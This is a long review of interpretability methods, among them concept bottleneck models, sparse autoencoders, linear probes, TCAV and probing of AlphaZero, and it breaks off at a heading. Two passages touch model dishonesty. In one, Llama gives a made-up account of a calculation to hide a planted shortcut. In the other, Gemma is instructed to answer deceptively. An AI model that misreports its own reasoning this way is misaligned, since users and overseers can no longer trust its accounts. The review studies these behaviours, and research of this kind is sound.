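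A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts, because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. The annotator assigned about eight labels to each chunk in a held-out sample. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002. The February release provides better evidence. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2 percent, which means that a case where a concept is present gets a higher score than a case where it is absent 96.2 percent of the time. Since absent cases outnumber present ones by about 4,000 to 1, the model could still produce many false positives.

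The independence loss is hard to compare between models because it depends on the size of the numbers as well as how closely they are related. Halving every entry of $\hat u$ would cut the loss to a quarter. The trend is also less clear than the developers suggest. They report that Steerling-8B's loss was 1.55, better than the 2.16 predicted by extrapolating from smaller models using compute alone. But it was much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second fit, which uses parameters and tokens separately and matches the smaller models more closely. The loss also rose sharply in the last third of the main run and again during instruction training.

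Known concept alignment is the most independent of the four measures. A language model rates how well the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most match the concept's name. The main run contains no loss for this, so the improvement in the smaller models is a real finding. However, the judge is again Mistral, which wrote the names. In Steerling-8B, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the main run and then declined. The final phase included a steering loss that was lower when concepts promoted typical words, so the last two values in the table are not independent of training.

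### How much the known concepts contribute

Concept contribution is meant to show how much of each prediction comes from concepts rather than the residual. For a logit with known part $A$, discovered part $B$ and residual part $R$, it equals

$$\frac{|A| + |B|}{|A| + |B| + |R|}.$$

The formula adds the known and discovered parts together and ignores their signs. Here are three invented ways to get almost exactly Steerling's score:

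| Known | Discovered | Residual | Logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 7 | −7 | 2 | 2 | 0.875 |

Labelled concepts account for most of the logit in the first row but contribute almost nothing in the second. In the third, the known and discovered parts cancel, so the whole logit comes from the residual. The reconstruction loss encourages some cancellation, because it trains the discovered part to correct anything in the known part that doesn't belong in $h$. The paper gives no separate figures for the known and discovered parts, and the February release also reports a combined figure, of over 84 percent.

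The missing split matters because the discovered concepts get their names only after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each one from the tokens that its vector promotes. Some are striking, such as those for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for typing errors. But most discovered concepts have coherence scores, computed from the model's vectors, of around 0.20 to 0.30, while most known ones score around 0.35 to 0.45. A language model rated both groups about 7 or 8 out of 10 for crispness, so its ratings did not reflect this difference. The names also describe only a concept's effect on the output. A variable that is active in legal texts but mainly promotes punctuation would be named after punctuation.

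Removing the residual is a more direct test of whether the model's predictions come from the concepts. Guide Labs says that doing so has "only a small effect" on several benchmark tasks and shows the comparison in a chart. The August paper gives no such scores for Steerling-8B, but it describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a residual from the start. That model did considerably worse. On HellaSwag, where guessing gives 0.25, it levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the model with a residual.

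This result is hard to reconcile with the 2025 models, which had no residual and still nearly matched ordinary ones. One possible reason is that the developers later confined the discovered concepts to 256 dimensions, which leaves them less room to replace the residual. The developers kept the residual because the model performed better with it, but they randomly dropped part of it during training so that the output layer could not rely on it completely.

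All of these measurements come from the company that built the model. In a short forum post about the February release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a pseudonymous author outside the company describes the model as a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before the output layer. The author warns that training this autoencoder to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

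The description fits the discovered part well. The warning is too strong for a model that somebody edits, because changing $k_i$ while holding the residual fixed changes each logit by a known amount. But it raises a valid concern about the unedited model, because the module splits only the last hidden state, after the main network has done nearly all of its work. By then, computations unrelated to "criminal trials" may have determined that the next word is "verdict", and the concept may only describe that word. The developers don't claim that the whole model is transparent. Removing only the known part and measuring how much worse the model performs would show how much it relies on the labelled concepts, but the paper doesn't report this test.

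## Dictionaries learned from finished models without labels

Guide Labs had to build its concept module into Steerling before training. Most language models have no such module, so researchers who want to name a model's internal variables train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the finished model's activity.

In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each layer computes a vector of 2,304 entries for each token. A single entry is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts, which researchers usually attribute to superposition. A typical sparse autoencoder (SAE) for this model learns a dictionary of 73,728 directions and reconstructs each vector from about 160 of them. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few directions, and researchers hope the resulting directions are the ones the model uses.

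Early results were encouraging. In two 2023 papers, one by Bricken and colleagues and the other titled *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, researchers trained SAEs on small language models and found directions for recognisable subjects such as DNA sequences and legal terms. Other teams soon did the same with much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* lists the doubts that followed. One group found apparently interpretable directions in language models with random, untrained weights, and others found that simpler methods did better on practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

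### From directions to names

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* names directions with a version of the method that Peng and colleagues describe. GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 texts on which a latent variable is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common, such as "sentiment terms". Another copy of GPT-4o-mini then receives this description and 100 texts, half of which activate the variable, and predicts which ones do. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. If the predictions are right for 46 of the 50 active texts and 44 of the 50 inactive ones, the score is 0.90, compared with about 0.50 for guessing.

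This score can be high even when a name is too broad. Suppose a variable is active only on texts about contract disputes. The inactive texts in the test are a random sample, so few of them will concern law, and the name "legal text" could get nearly every prediction right. The name would wrongly predict that the variable is active on a text about a murder trial, but the test is unlikely to contain one.

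### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (published in February 2026) first tests SAEs on artificial activity, as SynthSAEBench does, but with the directions packed more tightly. Each sample was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. Every SAE had 3,200 latent variables and a target of 20 active ones per sample, so none had to merge directions for lack of room. The researchers measured the share of the samples' variance that each SAE explained and how many true directions had a close match in its dictionary, with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

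When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active variables over a batch of samples, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which fixes the number for each sample, recovered 99.9 percent. The researchers think this stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success also shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so a lack of information does not explain the other designs' failure.

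In real models, some concepts are much more common than others. The researchers therefore repeated the test with concept frequencies ranging from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000. Each of the four designs now explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

The uneven frequencies make the gap between 71 percent and 9 percent less surprising. The most common 9 percent of directions account for about 59 percent of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by learning those and approximating the rest. The equal-frequency test is stronger evidence against judging an SAE by its reconstruction, because the SAEs in that test explained two thirds of the variance with almost no correct directions.

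### Random parts in a real SAE

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so the second part of the study tests how well an SAE scores when training can't freely adjust its directions or what activates them. The researchers made three restricted versions of each SAE. In the first, the dictionary directions stay at random values, and training adjusts only the encoder, which computes how active each variable is. In the second, training can change the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. In the third, the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts the directions and the thresholds for activity.

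They compared these versions with fully trained SAEs on three scores besides interpretability. Variance explained measures reconstruction. The probing score comes from SAEBench's sparse probing test with a single latent variable, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the SAE's values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

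The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. (For the interpretability of the version with directions near their random start, the paper gives both 0.87 and 0.88.)

| SAE | Variance explained | Interpretability | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
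| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary compares the best handicapped version on each score with the trained SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single handicapped version matched the trained SAE on all three. The version that scored 0.69 on probing scored only 0.55 on editing, and the version that scored 0.73 on editing scored only 0.66 on probing.

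The editing score also has a high baseline. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, the average of failing to change the targeted fact and preserving all the others. Fixed random directions scored 0.55, barely better than no edit. At one layer of Llama 3 8B, the score barely separated the fully trained SAE, at 0.527, from a handicapped SAE, at 0.485, that explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing.

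Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on variance explained. Each comparison used three seeds, which is too few to show that the remaining cases are ties. Training usually helped, though "nearly matched" fairly describes some of the scores.

### How random the baselines are

This kind of comparison is a null test, which shows how high a score can get without the property it is meant to detect. If an SAE with random directions gets 0.69 on probing, a trained SAE's 0.72 is weak evidence that it has found the model's own directions. With 73,728 variables to choose from, one may track a concept by chance.

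The test doesn't show that the trained directions are meaningless, because two SAEs can get similar scores for different reasons. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs. They recommend training the three handicapped versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap for each score.

The handicapped SAEs are also only partly random. In the two versions with restricted directions, training still determines which texts activate each variable, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on that. Consistent with this, both kinds of score were unchanged when Chanin shuffled the directions. The random encoder is a better control for these scores. Only about 30 percent of its variables had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Even so, some of the random encoder's variables received sensible names.

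A cosine similarity of 0.8 also leaves a direction a lot of freedom. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a concept's direction at right angles to it, the SAE can learn

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which obeys the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The paper calculates that a random start has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given concept, which is correct, but a direction can be useful with a much weaker match.

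This freedom explains only part of the result. When the researchers tightened the limit to require a similarity of 0.95 with the starting value, the best possible match with such a concept fell to 0.31, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The researchers suspect that ordinary SAEs also make most of their progress through small adjustments to random directions. In one ordinary training run, the explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 percent of the steps, when most directions had hardly moved, and ended at 0.86.

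### Do the same directions come back?

If an SAE finds directions that belong to the language model, another SAE trained on the same activity should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and found that they learned substantially different directions. However, Lan and colleagues had found in 2024 that the spaces spanned by SAE directions are similar even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the directions that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction. These directions fall into groups, and each group spans much the same small space in every run.

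This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis. The runs find the same space but different axes, so a name given to a direction in one run may not apply in another.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead of the seed. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activity and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the variables of two SAEs using the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the dictionary directions. A variable has a counterpart if both matchings give it the same partner, and it counts as shared if both similarities are also at least 0.7. The table shows the percentages for Gemma 2 2B.

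| SAE design | Tokens | Has a counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76 | 28 |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83 | 41 |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85 | 47 |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67 | 2 |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80 | 17 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83 | 29 |

Having a counterpart is weak evidence that a variable shares its counterpart's meaning. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the small-data variable responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. The names agreed only in the closely aligned example, where both variables responded to comparatives such as those followed by "than".

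The usual scores barely reflected these differences. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity almost as well as those trained on 500 million, and their probing accuracy was similar. Interpretability scores sometimes fell as the data increased. They also depended on which activity the researchers selected for training. Choosing vectors that lay far apart gave higher interpretability scores than random selection in 79 percent of comparisons, but worse reconstruction. Training on unusual activity could therefore raise interpretability scores without finding directions that recur in other training runs.

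Two details make the percentages hard to interpret. In two of the three published pairs, the matched variables have the same index number in both dictionaries, such as 2,782. With more than 16,000 variables, this is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random values. If directions stay close to where they started, shared starting values make the SAEs look more alike, and runs with different seeds would probably agree less. The paper also states that the number of training steps was fixed and each vector was used only once. With batches of 2,048, however, 5 million tokens provide about 2,400 steps and 500 million provide 244,000. The low agreement at 5 million may therefore reflect short training as well as too little data.

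Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data approach the same dictionary as the data grow, provided that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the dictionary's entries (identifiability). The differences between seeds suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice. If so, more data may never bring full agreement.

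### Rebuilding labelled concepts

Labelled concepts offer another way to check a dictionary. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, treat concept bottleneck models (CBMs) and SAEs as two ways to choose directions in a model's activity, with labels or by reconstruction. Because both give concepts values of zero or more, the researchers consider everything that can be built from a dictionary's directions $d_1, \dots, d_M$ without subtracting any of them:

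$$\mathcal{C}_D = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_j \alpha_j d_j \;:\; \alpha_j \ge 0\Big\}.$$

Geometrically, this set is a cone. The containment test asks whether the CBM's concept directions lie in the SAE's cone. For each concept direction $v_i$, it finds the best approximation that uses few SAE directions:

$$\alpha_i^* = \arg\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \Big\lVert v_i - \sum_j \alpha_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_j.$$

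Coverage is the total squared length of these approximations divided by the total squared length of the concept directions. If the cone contains every concept, coverage is 1, apart from the small effect of $\lambda$.

Coverage can be perfect even if no single SAE direction resembles the concept. If the concept is $(1, 0)$ and the SAE has the directions $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, their sum is the concept, so coverage is 1, but each has a similarity of only 0.5 with it. An engineer looking for a single variable that represents the concept would not find one.

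Rocchi and colleagues applied the test to image models. Their labelled concepts were 168 bird attributes and 3,545 concepts for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table shows coverage for TopK SAEs on two image models, ResNet-50 and DINOv2, by the share of latent variables that the researchers allowed to be active.

| Image model and data | 0.12% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 5% | 10% |
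|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The researchers recommend an intermediate level of sparsity, because activating more variables improves coverage but tends to make individual directions resemble the concepts less. They give the best range as 0.01 to 0.05 percent, but their results fit only if these numbers are fractions, or 1 to 5 percent. They also recommend a dictionary with twice as many directions as the activity has dimensions, and write that coverage levels off beyond that. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, however, coverage rose from 0.17 at twice the size to 0.71 at four times and 0.94 at eight times.

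High coverage isn't necessarily a good sign, because untrained SAEs with random directions scored higher than trained ones. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the random SAE had a coverage of 0.87 and the trained one 0.17. Random directions are spread more evenly, so their cone contains more of the space, including the labelled concepts. The improvement in coverage with less sparsity may therefore not mean that the SAE has found more meaningful directions.

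Other measures did separate trained from random SAEs. When the researchers predicted the CBM's concept values from all of the SAE's values, the trained SAE explained 71 percent of the variance on ImageNet and the random one 32 percent. This suggests that training organises the activity in ways related to human concepts. But the prediction can combine thousands of variables, so it doesn't show that any single variable should be named after a concept. The random SAEs were also completely untrained, which makes them easier to beat than the handicapped versions in the language-model study.

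The containment test has a further problem, because it compares directions with different jobs. An SAE's dictionary directions add up to the activity. A CBM's directions are the weights with which it detects concepts in the activity. Suppose that activity is $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$, with $d_1 = (1, 0)$ for caution and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ for courtesy. A detector that responds to caution and ignores courtesy needs weights at right angles to $d_2$, such as

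$$w = (1, -1.33) = 2.78\,d_1 - 2.22\,d_2.$$

The second coefficient is negative, so $w$ lies outside the cone. The best approximation is $d_1$ alone, and coverage is $1/(1 + 1.33^2) \approx 0.36$. A perfect SAE would therefore fail the test against a perfect detector. Low coverage for a trained SAE may come from this mismatch rather than bad directions.

### Concepts that help to predict text

An SAE keeps whatever helps to reconstruct the activity, even if it has no effect on what the model writes. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train the encoder for a different purpose. They cut passages of web text into three stretches of 16 tokens each. Llama 3.1 8B, the model under study, reads the first two. An encoder turns the activity at each token of the middle stretch into 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with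 a small set of trainable additions, receives these concepts and has to predict the last stretch. With $s_t$ for its tokens and $\mathcal{E}(a)$ for the encoded activity, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\big(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, \mathcal{E}(a)\big).$$

The decoder doesn't receive the original activity, so the encoder has to pass on everything useful through the concepts. The concept that a passage is about explosives, for example, gets one of the 16 places if it is useful to the decoder. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being active, so the researchers added a loss that pushes inactive concepts towards current activity. This kept more than 90 percent in use.

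After this stage, the researchers trained the decoder to answer questions about the model, such as what it assumes about the user's job. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to the answer. People can also look up which named concepts the decoder received for each answer.

Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on the same text for comparison. They scored each concept's description by how well a language model could use it to predict the concept's activity. They also tested whether any single concept could identify attributes of a user, such as marital status. The predictive concepts did better than the SAEs with fewer than 36 million training tokens. With more data, SAEs with 50 active variables overtook them, because the predictive concepts stopped improving at around 100 million tokens. Allowing more active concepts didn't help.

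To find the cause, the researchers trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These SAEs levelled off in the same way, which suggests that the cause is the prediction goal rather than the decoder. This may be because a few concepts are enough to predict the text well, after which training does little to refine the rest.

The predictive concepts worked better for answering questions about the user's gender and age, which were left out of training. From 36 million tokens onwards, the decoder with 16 concepts per token was about as accurate as LatentQA, a similar system that reads the full activity. A decoder trained to read concepts from a fixed SAE did poorly, so a dictionary that scores well on names is not always the best input for another model.

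The researchers also added a direction for a known concept, such as oceans or denim, to Llama's activity and checked the names of the 16 dictionary entries that best matched it. Both dictionaries reliably gave at least one related name, but the SAE gave more directly relevant names. Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying a model's activity.

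The short list of concepts can also leave out important information. In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama for a large prime number and included the answer in the request as a secret shortcut. When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, its reply tended to describe a clever but made-up calculation. The decoder's answers revealed the shortcut much more often. The decoder did best when the researchers removed the concept list and gave it the full activity, but its answers then no longer came with concepts that a person could check.

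Even with the list, a concept whose name matches the decoder's answer can be weak support for that answer. The researchers asked the decoder about 50 harmful requests that Llama had refused. About half the time it mentioned legal liability, although Llama usually cites the user's safety. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts, which the researchers treat as independent evidence. But the same description begins with "tokens like '.'", and a concept that responds to full stops could be active on almost any request. The concept would support the claim about refusals only if it were less active on harmless requests.

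The evidence is better in the case of an arithmetic mistake. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 percent of such comparisons. The concepts' names suggest that the model treats the numbers as dates, since 9/11 comes after 9/9. Meng and colleagues had already tested this idea in 2024 by suppressing neurons related to dates, and Llama's answers improved.

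## Reading a variable and changing it

Huang and colleagues read concepts from Llama's activity to study why it wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9, while Meng and colleagues changed that activity to study the same error. Reading can show that a model holds information about a concept, but researchers have to change the activity to find out whether the model uses that information.

### Linear probes and random labels

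A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a finished model's internal activity $h$ and turns it into a probability:

$$p(\text{concept} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

Researchers record the activity on labelled examples, fit $w$ and $b$ to some of them, and measure accuracy on the rest. High accuracy is ambiguous because a complex probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the model's answer.

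Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell whether a probe finds information in a model's representations or learns the task itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word in a sentence has. They then made a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

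| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the probe's high accuracy reveals little about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same probe did better with random rules (93.0) than with real grammar (92.3).

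A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps a probe memorise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) suggests that selectivity may depend on the model as well as the probe. Its probe reached 74.48 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the study, although another test in the study suggested the opposite. The researchers therefore question whether success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property. It is safer to treat it only as evidence against memorisation as the explanation for a probe's accuracy.

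Ruling out other explanations for a probe's score requires different controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, with an average advantage in AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

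### Concept activation vectors

A probe's weights also define a direction, and researchers can calculate how a small step in that direction would affect the model's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call such a direction a concept activation vector. To find the vector for "striped", they train a linear classifier to separate the model's activity on images of stripes from its activity on random images, and take the vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

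Let $s_k$ be the model's score for class $k$, such as "zebra", as a function of the activity $h$. The sensitivity of an image is

$$S(x) = \nabla s_k(h(x))^\top v,$$

which is positive if a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have it, the score is 0.8.

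Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time, and keep the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. At one layer, this test rejected "dotted", which had received a high score for zebras. But the concept images stay the same in every run, so the test mainly checks that the score doesn't depend on the choice of random images. Pictures of stripes that also share a background could still give a stable score.

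The score also does not measure the size of the effect. If the gradient is $(10, 1)$ for every zebra photograph, a concept in direction $(0, 1)$ gets the maximum score of 1, although an equal step in direction $(1, 0)$ would have ten times the effect. Kim and colleagues note that a version of the score could account for size.

One test of TCAV used networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The share of correct captions differed between networks. Testing the networks on images without captions showed how much each had relied on the picture. All of them relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but their reliance on it varied for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. TCAV also helped to explain why a model for grading eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate. The scores showed that the model's prediction of the mild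 grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

People supplied the class names and photographs for those networks, so it isn't surprising that human concepts fit them. AlphaZero is a harder case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether human chess concepts also fit the network's activity.

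The researchers defined each concept as a program that takes a position and returns a number. Some programs came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation combines expert-written scores for features such as king safety. The researchers wrote another 116, including some that detect pins and forks. They computed the concepts and AlphaZero's activity for positions from 100,000 recorded games. They then trained a linear probe for each concept at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training, with a penalty that kept most of each probe's 16,384 weights at zero.

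For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw board position, to see what the network's computation adds, and on random numbers, to see whether a probe could fit even meaningless input.

Stockfish's overall score is a difficult concept because it combines many judgements. A probe on the tenth layer explained very little of the score's variance early in training, but more than 75 percent after 64,000 steps. The probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. A second training run gave similar results.

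The probes predicted other concepts poorly. They could hardly predict the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and a few concepts scored near zero throughout. Many of the failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect the penalty is partly responsible, because information about many pawns may be spread over more of the network than the probe can use. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept.

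In all 12 extreme cases where the probe predicted a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's actual score, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for such captures, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's network has to account for more of them itself. The label "Stockfish's score" was therefore slightly wrong for what the probe had found, which also reflected pending captures.

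These results show that labels written by people can fit a model trained without those labels. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead extracted concepts from AlphaZero that people had not defined in advance. McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure only correlation. A probe for king safety could be detecting something that usually accompanies a safe king, and even if it detects king safety itself, the network may not use that information to choose a move.

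### Readable but unused

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense therefore couldn't help with the decision. A probe still recovered it with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50 percent for guessing.

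Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When one of the designs started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for use more directly. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes it, the researcher finds the direction from which a probe reads a concept, removes it from the activity, and measures how much the model's performance changes. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the removal is

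$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w.$$

Elazar and colleagues found that a concept's probing accuracy need not match its importance for the task. A small effect from removing one direction is also hard to interpret, because the model may encode the same concept in a second direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives this warning in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), a small study, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues separately examined the parts of an existing probe for truth. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and instructed it to answer "true" or "false" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the model's activity into 16,384 latent variables, and ranked these twice, by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 variables were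 in the top 100 of both rankings. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the variables the probe read most strongly were not the ones the answer depended on most.

The researchers then removed groups of variables and counted how often the answer changed. The table gives percentages.

| Variables removed | Main test | Average of five runs | Statements not used for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
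| High in both rankings | 13–27 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6.1 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The order is the same in all three columns, but on new statements the gap between the first two groups is only 3.7 points. The first group also leads partly because the researchers chose its variables for their influence on the answer. A third selection, which also considered how active each variable was, gives a better argument against relying on the probe's weights, because removing those variables changed 17.6 percent of the answers.

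Removing the shared variables made the model answer "true" less often, but did not make it honest or more accurate. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "true" to "false" and 4 changed the other way. The variables influenced whether the model answered "true", regardless of whether that answer was correct. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar separation in two smaller language models, where the variables behind a probe's score mostly differ from those that influence the text the model generates.

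### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) offers the simplest way to change a variable. The model predicts the concepts from an image, a person replaces a wrong value with the right one, and the label predictor runs again. The image, the other concept values and the label predictor's weights must stay the same, so that any change in the label comes from the correction.

When the label predictor uses the concepts as their names suggest, correcting the concept values reduces its errors. In Skirzyński and colleagues' tests with concepts from clinicians and annotators, supplying the true value of every concept roughly halved the error on both skin lesions and birds.

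Leakage can make true corrections lower accuracy instead of raising it. The model described earlier outputs 0.9 for "has wings" when it sees species A and 0.6 when it sees species B, and its label predictor chooses A above 0.75. If a person who knows that all birds have wings sets both values to 1, the label predictor chooses A every time, and accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent.

Parisini and colleagues found this in trained models as well. Besides the two models trained on coloured shapes, they compared a matched pair of models on each of two other artificial data sets. In each pair, the first model lost nothing relative to a label predictor trained on true concepts. The second model lost 30 points on one data set and 14 on the other.

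If correcting a concept improves a model's predictions, that is weaker evidence about what the variable means than if it doesn't. Concept embedding models (CEMs), which have a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept, are often trained with some concepts corrected. When a person marks "red breast" as present, the model predicts the species using the "present" vector, which it computed from the photograph and which may also encode the species. Training can make the vector for the correct answer more informative about the species than the other vector. The correction then improves the prediction for a reason largely unrelated to the breast. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on the bird photographs and one artificial data set, but not on three other data sets.

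### Moving one variable of a generator

A model that generates images or drives a vehicle has no label to check after a variable is changed, so the researcher examines the model's output. In a latent traversal, the researcher encodes one example, varies a single latent variable over a range such as −2 to 2, and decodes each version, keeping the other latent variables and any random noise in the decoder fixed. In the dSprites dataset, changing a variable named "horizontal position" should move the figure sideways without altering its size, shape or rotation.

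The effect of changing a variable can depend on the variables that stay fixed, so one traversal is not enough. For example, in Neumeier and colleagues' formula for lane changes, a researcher who varied $\lambda$ only at a high $\mu$ might conclude that $\lambda$ measures sideways distance in metres. Repeating the traversal from many starting points would reveal the dependence on $\mu$, and measuring every factor with a program would catch changes too small to see.

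A traversal tests only the decoder. If raising $z$ lengthens the gap in generated drives, $z$ controls following distance in the decoder's output. The encoder may still assign a high $z$ to drivers in heavy rain, so $z$ could be reliable for generating traffic but misleading as a description of a real driver. The earlier comparisons of driving styles apply the same test to policies that take $z$ as an input, changing $z$ and comparing whole journeys.

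### Adding a direction to a language model

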